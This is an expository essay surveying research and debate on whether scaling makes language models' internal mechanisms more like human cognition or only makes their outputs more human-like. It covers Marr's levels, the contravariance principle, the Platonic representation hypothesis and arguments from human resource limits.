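# Whether Scaling Makes Language Models Work More Like Human Minds, or Only Produce More Human-Like Outputs

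## What it would mean for a model to work like a human mind

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Over the past several years, developers have built larger and larger models, and the larger ones write, answer questions and reason in ways that look more human. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what this resemblance means. The computations inside the models may be becoming more like human cognition, or the models may be producing human-looking results in a different way. The answer matters to psychologists who want to use models as theories of the mind, and to anyone who assumes that a model in an unfamiliar situation will behave roughly as a person would.

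### From text to probabilities

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result, using numbers set during training. Those trained numbers are the model's parameters, and they stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, depend on the text. Researchers use "internal representations" to mean patterns in the activations.

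After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which multiplies the final activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

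Much of the research on models and people uses a quantity called surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log p(word | context)

Suppose a model reads "She stirred her coffee with a" and gives "spoon" a probability of 1 in 2 and "pencil" a probability of 1 in 1,024. A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so "spoon" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "pencil" has 10 bits. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Training on next-word prediction gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average surprisal of the training text.

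### What scaling and post-training change

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, its training data or its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). More parameters usually mean more layers and more activations per layer. The 21 models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested range from 14 million to 66 billion parameters and from 6 to 64 layers. More data means more examples of rare words, odd constructions and obscure facts. Scaling doesn't change the training task, which is to predict the next token. A model trained only on this task is called a base model.

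Post-training changes the task. Developers train the base model further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human judgements about which of two replies is better, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with another quiz question, because text on the internet often lists questions one after another. A post-trained model replies "Paris". Its probabilities no longer estimate what some author would have written next, so its surprisal values do not measure quite the same thing as a base model's. Heavy post-training of this sort also produces reasoning models, which write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

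A company's new model often has more parameters, more training data and more post-training than its last one. If the new model also behaves more like a person, researchers can't tell from that comparison which change was responsible. They therefore use model families such as Pythia, whose developers trained models of different sizes on the same text.

### Three levels of description

Whether two systems work alike depends on how closely one describes them. Most of the field uses three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and why that is the right problem to solve. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps that lead from input to output. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

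Marr illustrated his levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Addition produces a fair bill because the order of the goods doesn't change the total and returning an item cancels its price. At the algorithmic level, the register might store prices as decimal digits and carry from column to column. At the implementation level, it could use gears or transistors, and a child with a pencil could follow the same algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis and have nothing to do with wholes and parts. Each level describes the entire machine.

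Reading is another example. One theory holds that readers constantly predict upcoming words and find unpredictable ones harder to read. Kuribayashi and colleagues place this theory at the computational level, and it leaves open which algorithms and representations readers use. A language model also predicts upcoming words, so it shares at least part of the reader's problem, however each of them solves it.

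Nobody in the dispute claims that language models match brains at the implementational level. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) points out that brains use spiking neurons and electrochemical signals, while language models run on silicon chips that do floating-point arithmetic. The dispute is mostly about algorithms and representations, and "mechanism" below means both together.

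In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to a person if it reproduces only the person's inputs and outputs, and "strongly equivalent" if it also gets the algorithm right. An ordinary computer doing addition is only weakly equivalent to a person, because it returns the same sums but uses binary operations instead of the methods people learn in school.

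Language models raise the same problem on harder tasks. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern. Experimenters rewrote the pictures as grids of digits, and language models chose the right completions about as well as people did. This comparison covers only outputs, so the models could still have relied on different representations or searched for the answer in a different way.

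### Two machines that add

Imagine two machines that can add any pair of two-digit numbers without a mistake.

The column adder does what schoolchildren do. Given 36 + 57, it adds 6 and 7, writes 3 and carries 1. Then it adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, and prints 93.

The estimating adder never carries. One part of it behaves like a coarse ruler: it lays a length for 36 end to end with a length for 57 and reads off a total that is at most 4 out, say 90. Another part is a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 7 give 3. The machine prints whichever number ending in 3 lies closest to 90. That is 93, since 83 is further off. The method is safe as long as the ruler is, because numbers that share a last digit are 10 apart and only one of them can be within 4 of the reading. (It is less far-fetched than it sounds: researchers have traced a broadly similar combination inside a real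 language model.)

An examiner who tried all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would get the same answers from both machines. The machines are therefore weakly equivalent, and the examiner could not tell from their answers that they are not strongly equivalent.

Timing the two adders might tell them apart. The column adder needs an extra step whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so it should take longer on 36 + 57 than on 32 + 57. The estimating adder has no such step, but it might also take longer on 36 + 57 if its table is slower for big digits. A better test is to look for a jump in time as the sum of the last digits goes from 9 to 10. The column adder's time should rise abruptly there, but nothing in the estimating adder's method would cause a jump.

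The examiner can also rush the machines until they make errors. A hurried column adder may drop its carry and print 83, but a hurried estimating adder may misread its ruler as 87 and also print 83. A single error, even one that both machines make, therefore doesn't show whether they add the same way. The pattern of errors over many trials is more useful. Dropped carries make answers ten too low, and only on problems that have a carry. Misread rulers can make answers ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the problem has a carry.

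The cleanest test is to change something inside the machines. At some stage, each holds a 3 as the last digit of the answer. Suppose an engineer changes that 3 to an 8. The column adder has already carried into the tens column, so the tens digit stays at 9 and the machine prints 98. The estimating adder picks the number ending in 8 that is closest to 90, so it prints 88.

How different the machines are still depends on how much detail we use to describe them. The loose description "work out the last digit and then settle the tens" fits both. In a more detailed description, even two column adders can differ, if one stores its digits in decimal and the other in binary. A claim that a model and a person share a mechanism therefore means little until somebody specifies the level of detail.

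### Evidence from real models and real people

Researchers use three kinds of evidence. For behavioural evidence, they compare what models and people produce, such as answers, errors and choices, and how hard each item is for them. For representational evidence, they check whether a model's activations are organised like human brain activity or human similarity judgements. For causal evidence, they change something inside a system and see whether its behaviour changes as a proposed mechanism predicts.

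Behaviour can reveal more about how a mind works than the adders' answer sheets suggest. Pylyshyn describes an experiment from the 1960s in which Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few letters and then decide whether a new letter was among them. Each extra letter in memory added a roughly constant amount of time, which suggests that people check the letters one by one, though they had no sense of searching. The added time per letter was the same whether or not the new letter was in the set. If people stopped when they found a match, they would need only about half as many checks on average when the letter was in the set, so Sternberg's data pointed to a search that always runs to the end of the list. Pylyshyn adds that the full picture is more complicated and still disputed.

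Response times can also mislead researchers about how a mind works. In experiments by Steven Kosslyn, people memorised a map, pictured it, and took longer to "see" a second landmark the further it lay from the first. Many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. When Pylyshyn's group instead asked people to imagine a light turning off at one landmark as another turned on elsewhere, distance no longer affected response time. Pylyshyn argued that Kosslyn's subjects had been acting out what they knew about scanning a real picture. The same worry applies more strongly to language models, because their training text is a vast record of what people know and how they express it. A human-like pattern in a model's output may come from that record rather than from human-like processing.

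A standard language model sends every token through the same stack of layers, so it has no hesitation to time. Researchers have to use another measure instead, often surprisal. The assumption that connects a quantity in the model to a human measurement is called a linking hypothesis, and Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper, argues that processing times and verbal reports cannot favour one computational model over its rivals unless the model's states correspond to definite kinds of brain state, so mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain.

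Finding similar representations inside two systems is weaker evidence that they work alike than it appears. An investigator who searched the two adders for a last digit would find it in both. Marr put representations and algorithms on the same level, but Tosato and colleagues argue that similar representations show only that two systems have reached similar intermediate results, whatever operations produced them. They note that networks of quite different designs, including older ones that read a sentence strictly word by word, all have activations that correlate with brain recordings, and that there is no agreement on which correlates best. Such a match rules out some mechanisms but seldom leaves just one.

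Intervention comes closest to settling whether a model works like a human mind. Tosato and colleagues would take similar effects from similar disturbances as a sign of a shared algorithm. But interventions are less precise in people than in models. An investigator can change a single activation in a model, observe the effect and then restore the original value. The evidence on language in people comes largely from brain injuries and electrical stimulation, which affect many cells at once.

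Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about scaling. Some think that as models grow and predict better, their representations and algorithms become more like those of human cognition. Others think that only the outputs become more human-like, while the computations behind them stay unlike human ones or become even less like them. A third group thinks that the comparisons made so far are not enough to determine which of these views is right.

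## The view that scaling brings mechanisms together

Nobody in the dispute denies that models with more parameters and more training data predict text better. Researchers who expect convergence add that if a task is hard enough, only a few mechanisms can do it, so a model that becomes very good at language will probably end up with some of the representations and algorithms that people use.

### Hard tasks leave few solutions

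Two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to share a mechanism than two that both solve an easy one. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. One task counts as harder than another if every system that solves it also solves the other, so adding demands to a task can only rule out solutions. After enough demands, the remaining solutions will tend to resemble each other in the ways that matter for the task.

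Suppose the examiner now asks the two adding machines for sums of thirty-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones. The column adder repeats the same step thirty times. The estimating adder fails, because its ruler would have to measure a thirty-digit length to within 4 units. The harder task eliminates one mechanism, but a decimal column adder and a binary one both still pass, so the principle predicts similarity only down to some level of detail.

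A language model's task gets harder when it must predict text with less error. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the principle as a comparison between tasks for networks of a fixed size, but developers usually reduce prediction error by adding parameters. Adding parameters makes harder tasks solvable, which narrows the range of solutions, but it also gives networks more ways to do the same task. Scaling therefore brings mechanisms together only if the narrowing is the stronger effect.

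### The precedent of vision

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply the principle to language. Their main precedent is vision. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel discovered that neurons at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed that similar edge detectors emerge in an artificial network trained to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, also developed edge filters in its early layers, and its later layers resembled later stages of the primate visual system. Octopuses and their relatives are a biological parallel, since their visual systems evolved separately from those of primates but share features with them.

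Futrell and Mahowald contrast vision with sorting a list of numbers, for which programmers have proposed scores of algorithms. A visual system has to be fast and reliable, and recognise the same object in different light. They think language is more like vision than sorting, because a speaker must store a large vocabulary and cope with new contexts, all quickly. They also see a parallel in how people and language models handle agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". According to one theory, human readers find the right noun by searching memory for a word with matching features, and language models seem to do something similar. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the evidence is less clear for language than for vision, and that even in vision the value of neural networks as models is disputed.

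### A mathematical version

Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into theorems about artificial networks, using two standards of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of the activations in one, plus constants, reproduce the activations in the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. Suppose a layer in one network has a unit for an object's height and another for its width, while a layer in a second network has a unit for height plus width and another for height minus width. Weighted sums of either pair give the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

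Between layers, a network applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step affects "height minus width" differently from "height" or "width". If the two networks divide up the information differently before the step, they will generally no longer match after it, even weakly. Yamins and Nayebi proved that two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the step must also match unit by unit, at least for the units that the task uses. The guarantee is:

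share of matched units ≥ *m*(ε) / *d*

*d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m*(ε) is the smallest number of them that a network of this design needs to reduce its error to ε. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 700, at least 70% must match. A stricter error target can only raise *m*, so better performance strengthens the guarantee as long as the layer stays the same size. Yamins and Nayebi also proved that, in networks without redundant units, a match at the last layer implies matches at the earlier ones, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter values.

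A larger model usually has a larger *d*, which weakens the guarantee unless *m* grows too. Yamins and Nayebi think *m* probably does grow, because larger models trained with more data and compute keep getting better at predicting new text, which suggests that the added units are useful. They have not measured *m* in a real model, but they suggest doing so by removing units or retraining with narrower layers.

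The argument is less secure when extended from networks to brains. Yamins and Nayebi assume that brains, too, have little redundancy, and speculate that evolution favoured this because it saves energy. The theorem about earlier layers also requires a match at the last layer. Two language models could be matched on their scores for the next token, but a person produces no such scores, so it is unclear where the comparison would begin.

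### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. A photograph and a written description of a beach reflect the same scene, so a vision model and a language model may learn similar representations of it. Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that appearances reflect a deeper reality.

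They gave three reasons to expect scaling to strengthen the effect. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. This is close to the contravariance principle, and it applies to more varied training data and to post-training on many kinds of instruction. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) later tested the hypothesis against research on the brain in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*.

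Another reason is that two small models may lack the capacity to represent the best solution and so learn different approximations, while two models with more parameters can both get close to it.

Finally, training tends to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues argue that this bias grows with scale. If so, it would offset the extra room that bigger networks have to differ. As evidence of such a bias, Futrell and Mahowald note that networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their training data often do better on new data than more restricted networks. But what counts as simple may depend on the learner. In artificial networks, the bias seems to come from the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In the visual cortex, Futrell and Mahowald attribute the sparse activity of neurons to the energy that firing uses. These two pressures may favour different solutions.

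To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours. Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. They give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then list the 10 items whose activations are closest to those of each item in each model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists ÷ *k*)

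where *k* is the length of each list. If the beach photograph and its caption have 2 of their 10 neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2. Identical lists would give a score of 1, and unrelated ones would give about 0.01.

As language models improved, their similarity scores with vision models rose, but only to about 0.16. When each model lists an item's ten nearest neighbours, that score means the two lists share fewer than two on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences. Yamins and Nayebi would expect much greater similarity between two networks that had learned the same task.

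### Correcting for model size

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Many similarity measures give unrelated models a score above zero, and for some measures this chance score rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

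Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that the beach photograph might be paired with a caption about a train. They recalculated the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. Since the shuffled items have no real connection, these scores show how much similarity arises by chance. A high value from this set becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

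Raw scores below the threshold count as zero. If shuffled items often reach 0.35, a raw score of 0.40 gives a corrected score of only about 0.08.

After this correction, measures that compare the overall layout of the representations lost most of their upward trend. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local relationships and named this narrower claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

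In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that "local" was the wrong restriction. The local measure that survived depended only on which items were neighbours, while the global measures that failed also depended on distances or other numerical relations. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then counted how many links two models had in common.

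After the same correction for size, agreement on these links persisted and generally rose with model capacity, as agreement on neighbours did. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. They found the same pattern when comparing video and text.

The remaining agreement is therefore mainly about which items are related, and much less about how closely they are related. Similarly, a street map and a metro diagram can show the same stations next to each other but at different distances. This is evidence of convergence only in representations, and at a fairly coarse level. As Tosato and colleagues argued, two systems can reach similar representations by different operations.

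### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints replies from other researchers alongside its main articles. In one reply, *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) imagines two aliens with billions of years of separate evolution. They spend a year absorbing nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in those brains to correspond to ours. Resnik uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the assumption that they must correspond because the aliens do something so human so well.

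In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their April 2026 reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald accept the alien analogy as a good picture of the present situation. They are more confident of convergence than Resnik, but they also argue that it would be negligent not to study alien brains. This is a good reason to study language models but not much of a reason to expect convergence, because scientists could learn a great deal from an alien brain that handled language in a completely different way.

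Resnik points out that sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey at sea, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks, and might find a more abstract level at which the two mechanisms correspond. They may be right, but the example still shows that a hard task can leave room for different mechanisms. It doesn't rule out convergence, since sharks and dolphins also evolved similar streamlined bodies.

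Resnik's example from computing is weaker. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it. One program can calculate the numbers in order from the start, while another finds each number by first solving the same problem for the two before it. The programs get the same answers by different algorithms, but the task is easy, and the contravariance principle allows for many solutions to easy tasks.

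Resnik also argues that language is hard partly because it consists of distinct subproblems, whereas the principle depends on competing constraints within a single problem. A task can be hard because it has many parts, even if each part has several solutions. Suppose language consisted of five separate problems, each with three workable solutions. Two systems that picked their solutions at random would agree on all five only once in 3⁵ = 243 times.

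Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated the divisions between sound, grammar, meaning and context. They cite experiments from the 1990s as evidence that people process these together. If they are right, a mechanism for language has to satisfy many constraints at once, which strengthens the comparison with vision. The dispute then depends on how interconnected language processing is, and experiments can investigate that.

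Resnik would still want evidence of shared mechanisms before treating language models as stand-ins for people. Medical researchers use mice to study tumours and ferrets to study influenza because they already knew that mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with humans and that ferret lungs work like human lungs. Futrell and Mahowald agree that theoretical reasons to expect convergence don't show that it has happened, but they think research on language models has already found promising parallels.

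### From models to people

The re-tests by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues compared models with other models. Even a vision model and a language model share more than the world they represent, because both are artificial networks trained by adjusting parameters to reduce an error, and both learn from material people produced, whether photographs or captions. Models could converge for these reasons without becoming any more like people. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies for evidence that the convergence extends to people and judged that evidence favourable overall, although the studies disagreed about whether size itself helps.

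The contravariance principle also requires the two systems to face the same task under similar constraints. A base model has to predict the next token, while a listener has to work out what somebody means and often what to do about it, and prediction may be only part of that. People also work under limits on memory and time that models don't share.

Language models also learn from far more data than people do. In *A promise of LLMs*, another of the commentaries, Wilcox and Newport (2026) compare about 30 trillion words for a large language model with roughly 100 million for a person, a ratio of 300,000 to 1. They are sympathetic to the contravariance principle but think this gap is large enough to call it into question. With so much data, a model can succeed using methods that would fail on the few examples a child has to learn from. Increasing the training data therefore improves the model's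 predictions but takes the model further from the conditions under which people learn.

Futrell and Mahowald accept that models need far more data than people do and learn along a different path, but argue that the representations a model ends up with may still reveal how people represent language. This is possible, but the contravariance principle gives less reason to expect it when one learner faces a constraint that the other does not.

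Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, give a different reason to expect convergence. They argue that language contains abstractions people have developed over many generations, and that any sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, will pick them up. Number words are one example, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. On this account, a child and a model can acquire similar concepts because they learn from the same language, even though the model needs far more of it.

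This argument supports shared concepts better than shared algorithms. A child and a model might both learn from language what "thirty-six" and "fifty-seven" mean, but still add them in different ways. Lupyan and colleagues themselves warn against taking the analogy between artificial and biological networks too strictly.

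## The view that scaling brings only outputs together

Even researchers who hope for convergence worry about the gap in training data. Others see it as one of several reasons not to expect convergence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people write, so these researchers expect its outputs to look more human as it grows. They don't think training similarly pushes the steps that produce those outputs to become more human.

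People who hold this view often confuse two claims. Non-convergence is the claim that a large model's mechanisms are about as unlike ours as a small model's. Divergence is the claim that scaling makes the mechanisms less like ours. Suppose someone could score how much a model's mechanisms differ from a person's, at an agreed level of detail, and a small model scored 40. A much larger model would show non-convergence if it also scored 40, and divergence if it scored 60. A difference between brains and computers that stays the same at every model size supports only non-convergence. An argument for divergence has to explain why size itself matters, and the main candidate is an argument about human limits.

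### Minds shaped by limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2020) argues that limits on time, computation and communication shape much of human intelligence. People live for less than a million hours, so they have to learn from few examples. They can do only a little calculation at once, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy what they know into another person's brain, so they need language, teaching and culture.

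Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as an example. Twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube, but people usually take about 50. They can't search through the vast number of possible solutions, so they fix one part of the cube at a time with short sequences they have memorised. A computer that searches further finds a shorter route to the same solved cube. The extra computing power makes the method less human but doesn't change the result.

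Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use human limits to choose between theories of the mind. Any behaviour could come from endlessly many mechanisms, so they assume that people make the best use of the resources they have. In simplified form, they look for the mechanism, among those a brain could run, with the highest value of:

expected reward − cost of computation

Suppose a method earns 100 points for each correct answer and loses points for the computation it uses. A quick rule gets 80% of problems right and loses 1 point per problem, while a thorough method gets 95% right and loses 20. The quick rule is better, averaging 79 points to the thorough method's 75. If the penalty for computation falls to a tenth, the quick rule averages 79.9 points and the thorough method 93. The best mechanism has changed, although on at least 75% of the problems both methods give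 the right answer. But if the same method is best under both penalties, the reduction doesn't change the best mechanism.

### Four limits compared

Milena Rmus, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal apply this reasoning to language models in Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, written when GPT-5.1 was current. They contrast people and models on computation, data, time and algorithms, and conclude that scaling will only widen the gap between them. All three work at Roundtable, which sells a service for telling humans from AI, with prices starting at 99 dollars a month according to Biometric Update's *Roundtable launches system to detect bots using behavioral biometrics*. The company has a commercial interest in the gap lasting, which is a reason to check each limit in the argument separately.

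Measured in words, language models learn from far more data than people do. Griffiths calculated that the 400 billion tokens used to train the 2020 model GPT-3 would take about 5,000 years to say aloud at 150 words a minute. At that speed, the 30 trillion words that Wilcox and Newport give for a large model would take about 380,000 years. But people also learn from their senses, and Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal themselves put vision at millions of bits per second. Even one million bits per second would add up to about 400 trillion bits over twenty years of waking life, compared with roughly 1,400 trillion bits for 30 trillion words stored as plain text. Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal reply that people discard almost everything they see. Either way, the gap in linguistic data remains huge, and adding training text widens it.

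Time is harder to compare. Running 10,000 chips for three months uses more than 20 million chip-hours, at least twenty times the hours in a human life. A trained model can take seconds or minutes to answer, while a driver who sees a child in the road has to react at once.

*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites two classic estimates of how many items human working memory can hold, George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two" from 1956 and Nelson Cowan's four from 2001. A model's nearest equivalent is its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 54 models a window of 4,096 tokens, about a thousand times Cowan's estimate. Some current models accept a million tokens.

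However, a context window is more like a page in front of a reader than like working memory. Hou and colleagues asked models to repeat lists of digits that stayed visible in the window. The models got nine-digit lists right 75% of the time, against 33% for people working from memory. But they repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people, so a large window isn't equivalent to a larger human working memory.

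The contrast is greatest in communication. If each spoken word carries about 10 bits of information, speech at 150 words a minute transmits 25 bits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. A fast network connection can copy it in two minutes, but a person would need about 1,400 years to say that much. Scaling doesn't loosen this limit, because computers never had it, and small models are even easier to copy than large ones.

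Scaling therefore directly loosens the limits on data and computation. Developers decide separately whether to lengthen the context window, and copying is possible at every model size. Only some of the four contrasts give a reason to expect scaling to make models work less like human minds, while the others support the view that scaling will not bring the two closer.

Adding parameters may even make models more like brains in one respect. The Roundtable essay puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. If a synapse is roughly comparable to a parameter, the brain has 1,400 to 14,000 times as many as a model with 70 billion parameters. Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal answer that the brain can use only a little of this capacity at any moment, because its signals are slow and its energy supply is limited. They may be right, but then the relevant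 limit is the amount of computation per moment, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of that.

The essay's evidence on scaling comes from two earlier studies, in which newer and larger models did not necessarily agree more with people. Agreement concerns outputs, so if it doesn't rise, that counts against the idea that outputs are converging but reveals little about mechanisms.

The three later worked with Griffiths to measure process more directly. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cognitive tasks can separate people from AI by how they arrive at their behaviour. In a company article, *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy report that the test is robust when the AI lacks full access to the detector and to the features it measures. This is good evidence that differences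 remain, but weaker evidence that they are growing, since a detector could work even if they were not.

### Differences that size does not remove

Tosato and colleagues list several differences between brains and language models that come from the models' basic design, which usually stays the same as they grow. Brain regions are specialised and sparsely connected, and a developing brain prunes many of its synapses, while standard language models have dense connections throughout. The brain also sends signals back to earlier stages and maintains an internal state that it constantly updates, while a model passes activations forward through its layers. People keep learning all their lives, but training a finished model on new material can erase some of what it learned before.

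Tosato and colleagues suggest that the difference in algorithms may widen with scale, because models have almost unlimited computing resources and little pressure to be efficient, but they don't measure such a trend. Developers do have reasons to economise, since chips and electricity are expensive. One result is the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. Tosato and colleagues regard this as a step towards the brain's specialisation, but a limited one, because the parts are not connected to each other or arranged in a hierarchy.

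Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models are not coming to work like human minds. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and models at each: grounding in the world, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. For example, a listener recognises the threat in "say that again and see what happens" partly from the speaker's voice and face, but a model may get only the words. The paper describes text generation as a random walk from token to token. In its view, scale makes the probabilities of the steps more accurate without adding any check against reality.

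The random walk describes a model's outputs but not how the model produces them. One could describe a person's typing the same way, by listing the probability of each next word, and learn nothing about the thinking behind it. A model might calculate its probabilities from crude word associations or from a detailed representation of the situation in the text.

Experiments can also test some of the fault lines directly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models lack metacognition entirely. Hou and colleagues gave models two-choice questions, asked how confident they were in each answer, and estimated how often a correct answer would get higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%, people scored 71% and the models averaged 57%. But the probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did. The models therefore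 had information about their likely errors but reported it badly. This is a real difference from people, though a smaller one than if the models had no such information.

The best reply to non-convergence is that systems with different designs can still use the same algorithm, as Marr's cash register could whether it ran on gears or transistors. Futrell and Mahowald add that when networks of different designs arrive at similar representations, those representations are useful hypotheses about the brain. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) argues that the remaining gap comes from training objectives, data and design, which more scale would not fix. Listing the differences can't settle this, because some of them may not affect the algorithm.

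### Predicting a person and being one

Even if a model's design allows human-like thinking, its training may favour something else. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write is a different task from being a person, and often a harder one. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8,633, 89, 97". A model reads 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next.

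Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend hours on a text, while a base model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. The model therefore has less time per word than a careful writer.

Errors show the difference most clearly. A child who adds in columns but forgets to carry one time in five will answer 36 + 57 with 93 four times out of five and with 83 otherwise. An ideal predictor gives 93 a probability of 0.8 and 83 a probability of 0.2. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it makes the child's mistake at the child's rate without forgetting anything. Suppose another model did the sum once, with the same random slips as the child, and put all its probability on the answer it got. It would do terribly in training, because its surprisal would be infinite whenever the child wrote the other answer.

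Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained to predict text ended up thinking as people do. In a review published with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader objects that this conclusion depends on whether the tasks are different, not on which is harder. The difficulty of perfect prediction is also weak evidence of what an actual model learns. One reply to the post describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a trained player might choose at random and win a third of the time.

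A stronger reply is that modelling how people think may be the most compact way to predict them. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 3,645 require a carry from the last digits. A model could memorise the child's possible mistake on each of these, or it could learn that the child adds in columns and sometimes drops the carry. Learning the rule takes much less space and also works for longer numbers, so limited capacity favours it, at least for systematic errors. Random slips have no pattern to learn beyond their frequency.

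However, a compressed description need not match the human process. A model could add by the estimating adder's method and then, whenever the last digits sum to 10 or more, subtract 10 one time in five. For two-digit numbers, this procedure is nearly as compact as the child's and predicts the same answers.

As with the contravariance principle, scaling may have opposing effects. More varied training data favours general procedures, but more parameters leave room to memorise cases or to keep several methods side by side. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not reward a model for making a child's mistakes.

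### Are models moving away from people?

Some of the most direct evidence for divergence comes from "impossible languages", artificial languages with patterns that linguists think no human language could have, such as scrambled word order. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models learn these languages better than smaller ones, and rely less on grammatical structure and more on meaning. If people could never learn such languages, larger models are becoming less human in what they can learn. The shift towards meaning is harder to interpret, because people also rely on meaning. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that models with restricted resources relied more on world knowledge and less on grammar, as people do.

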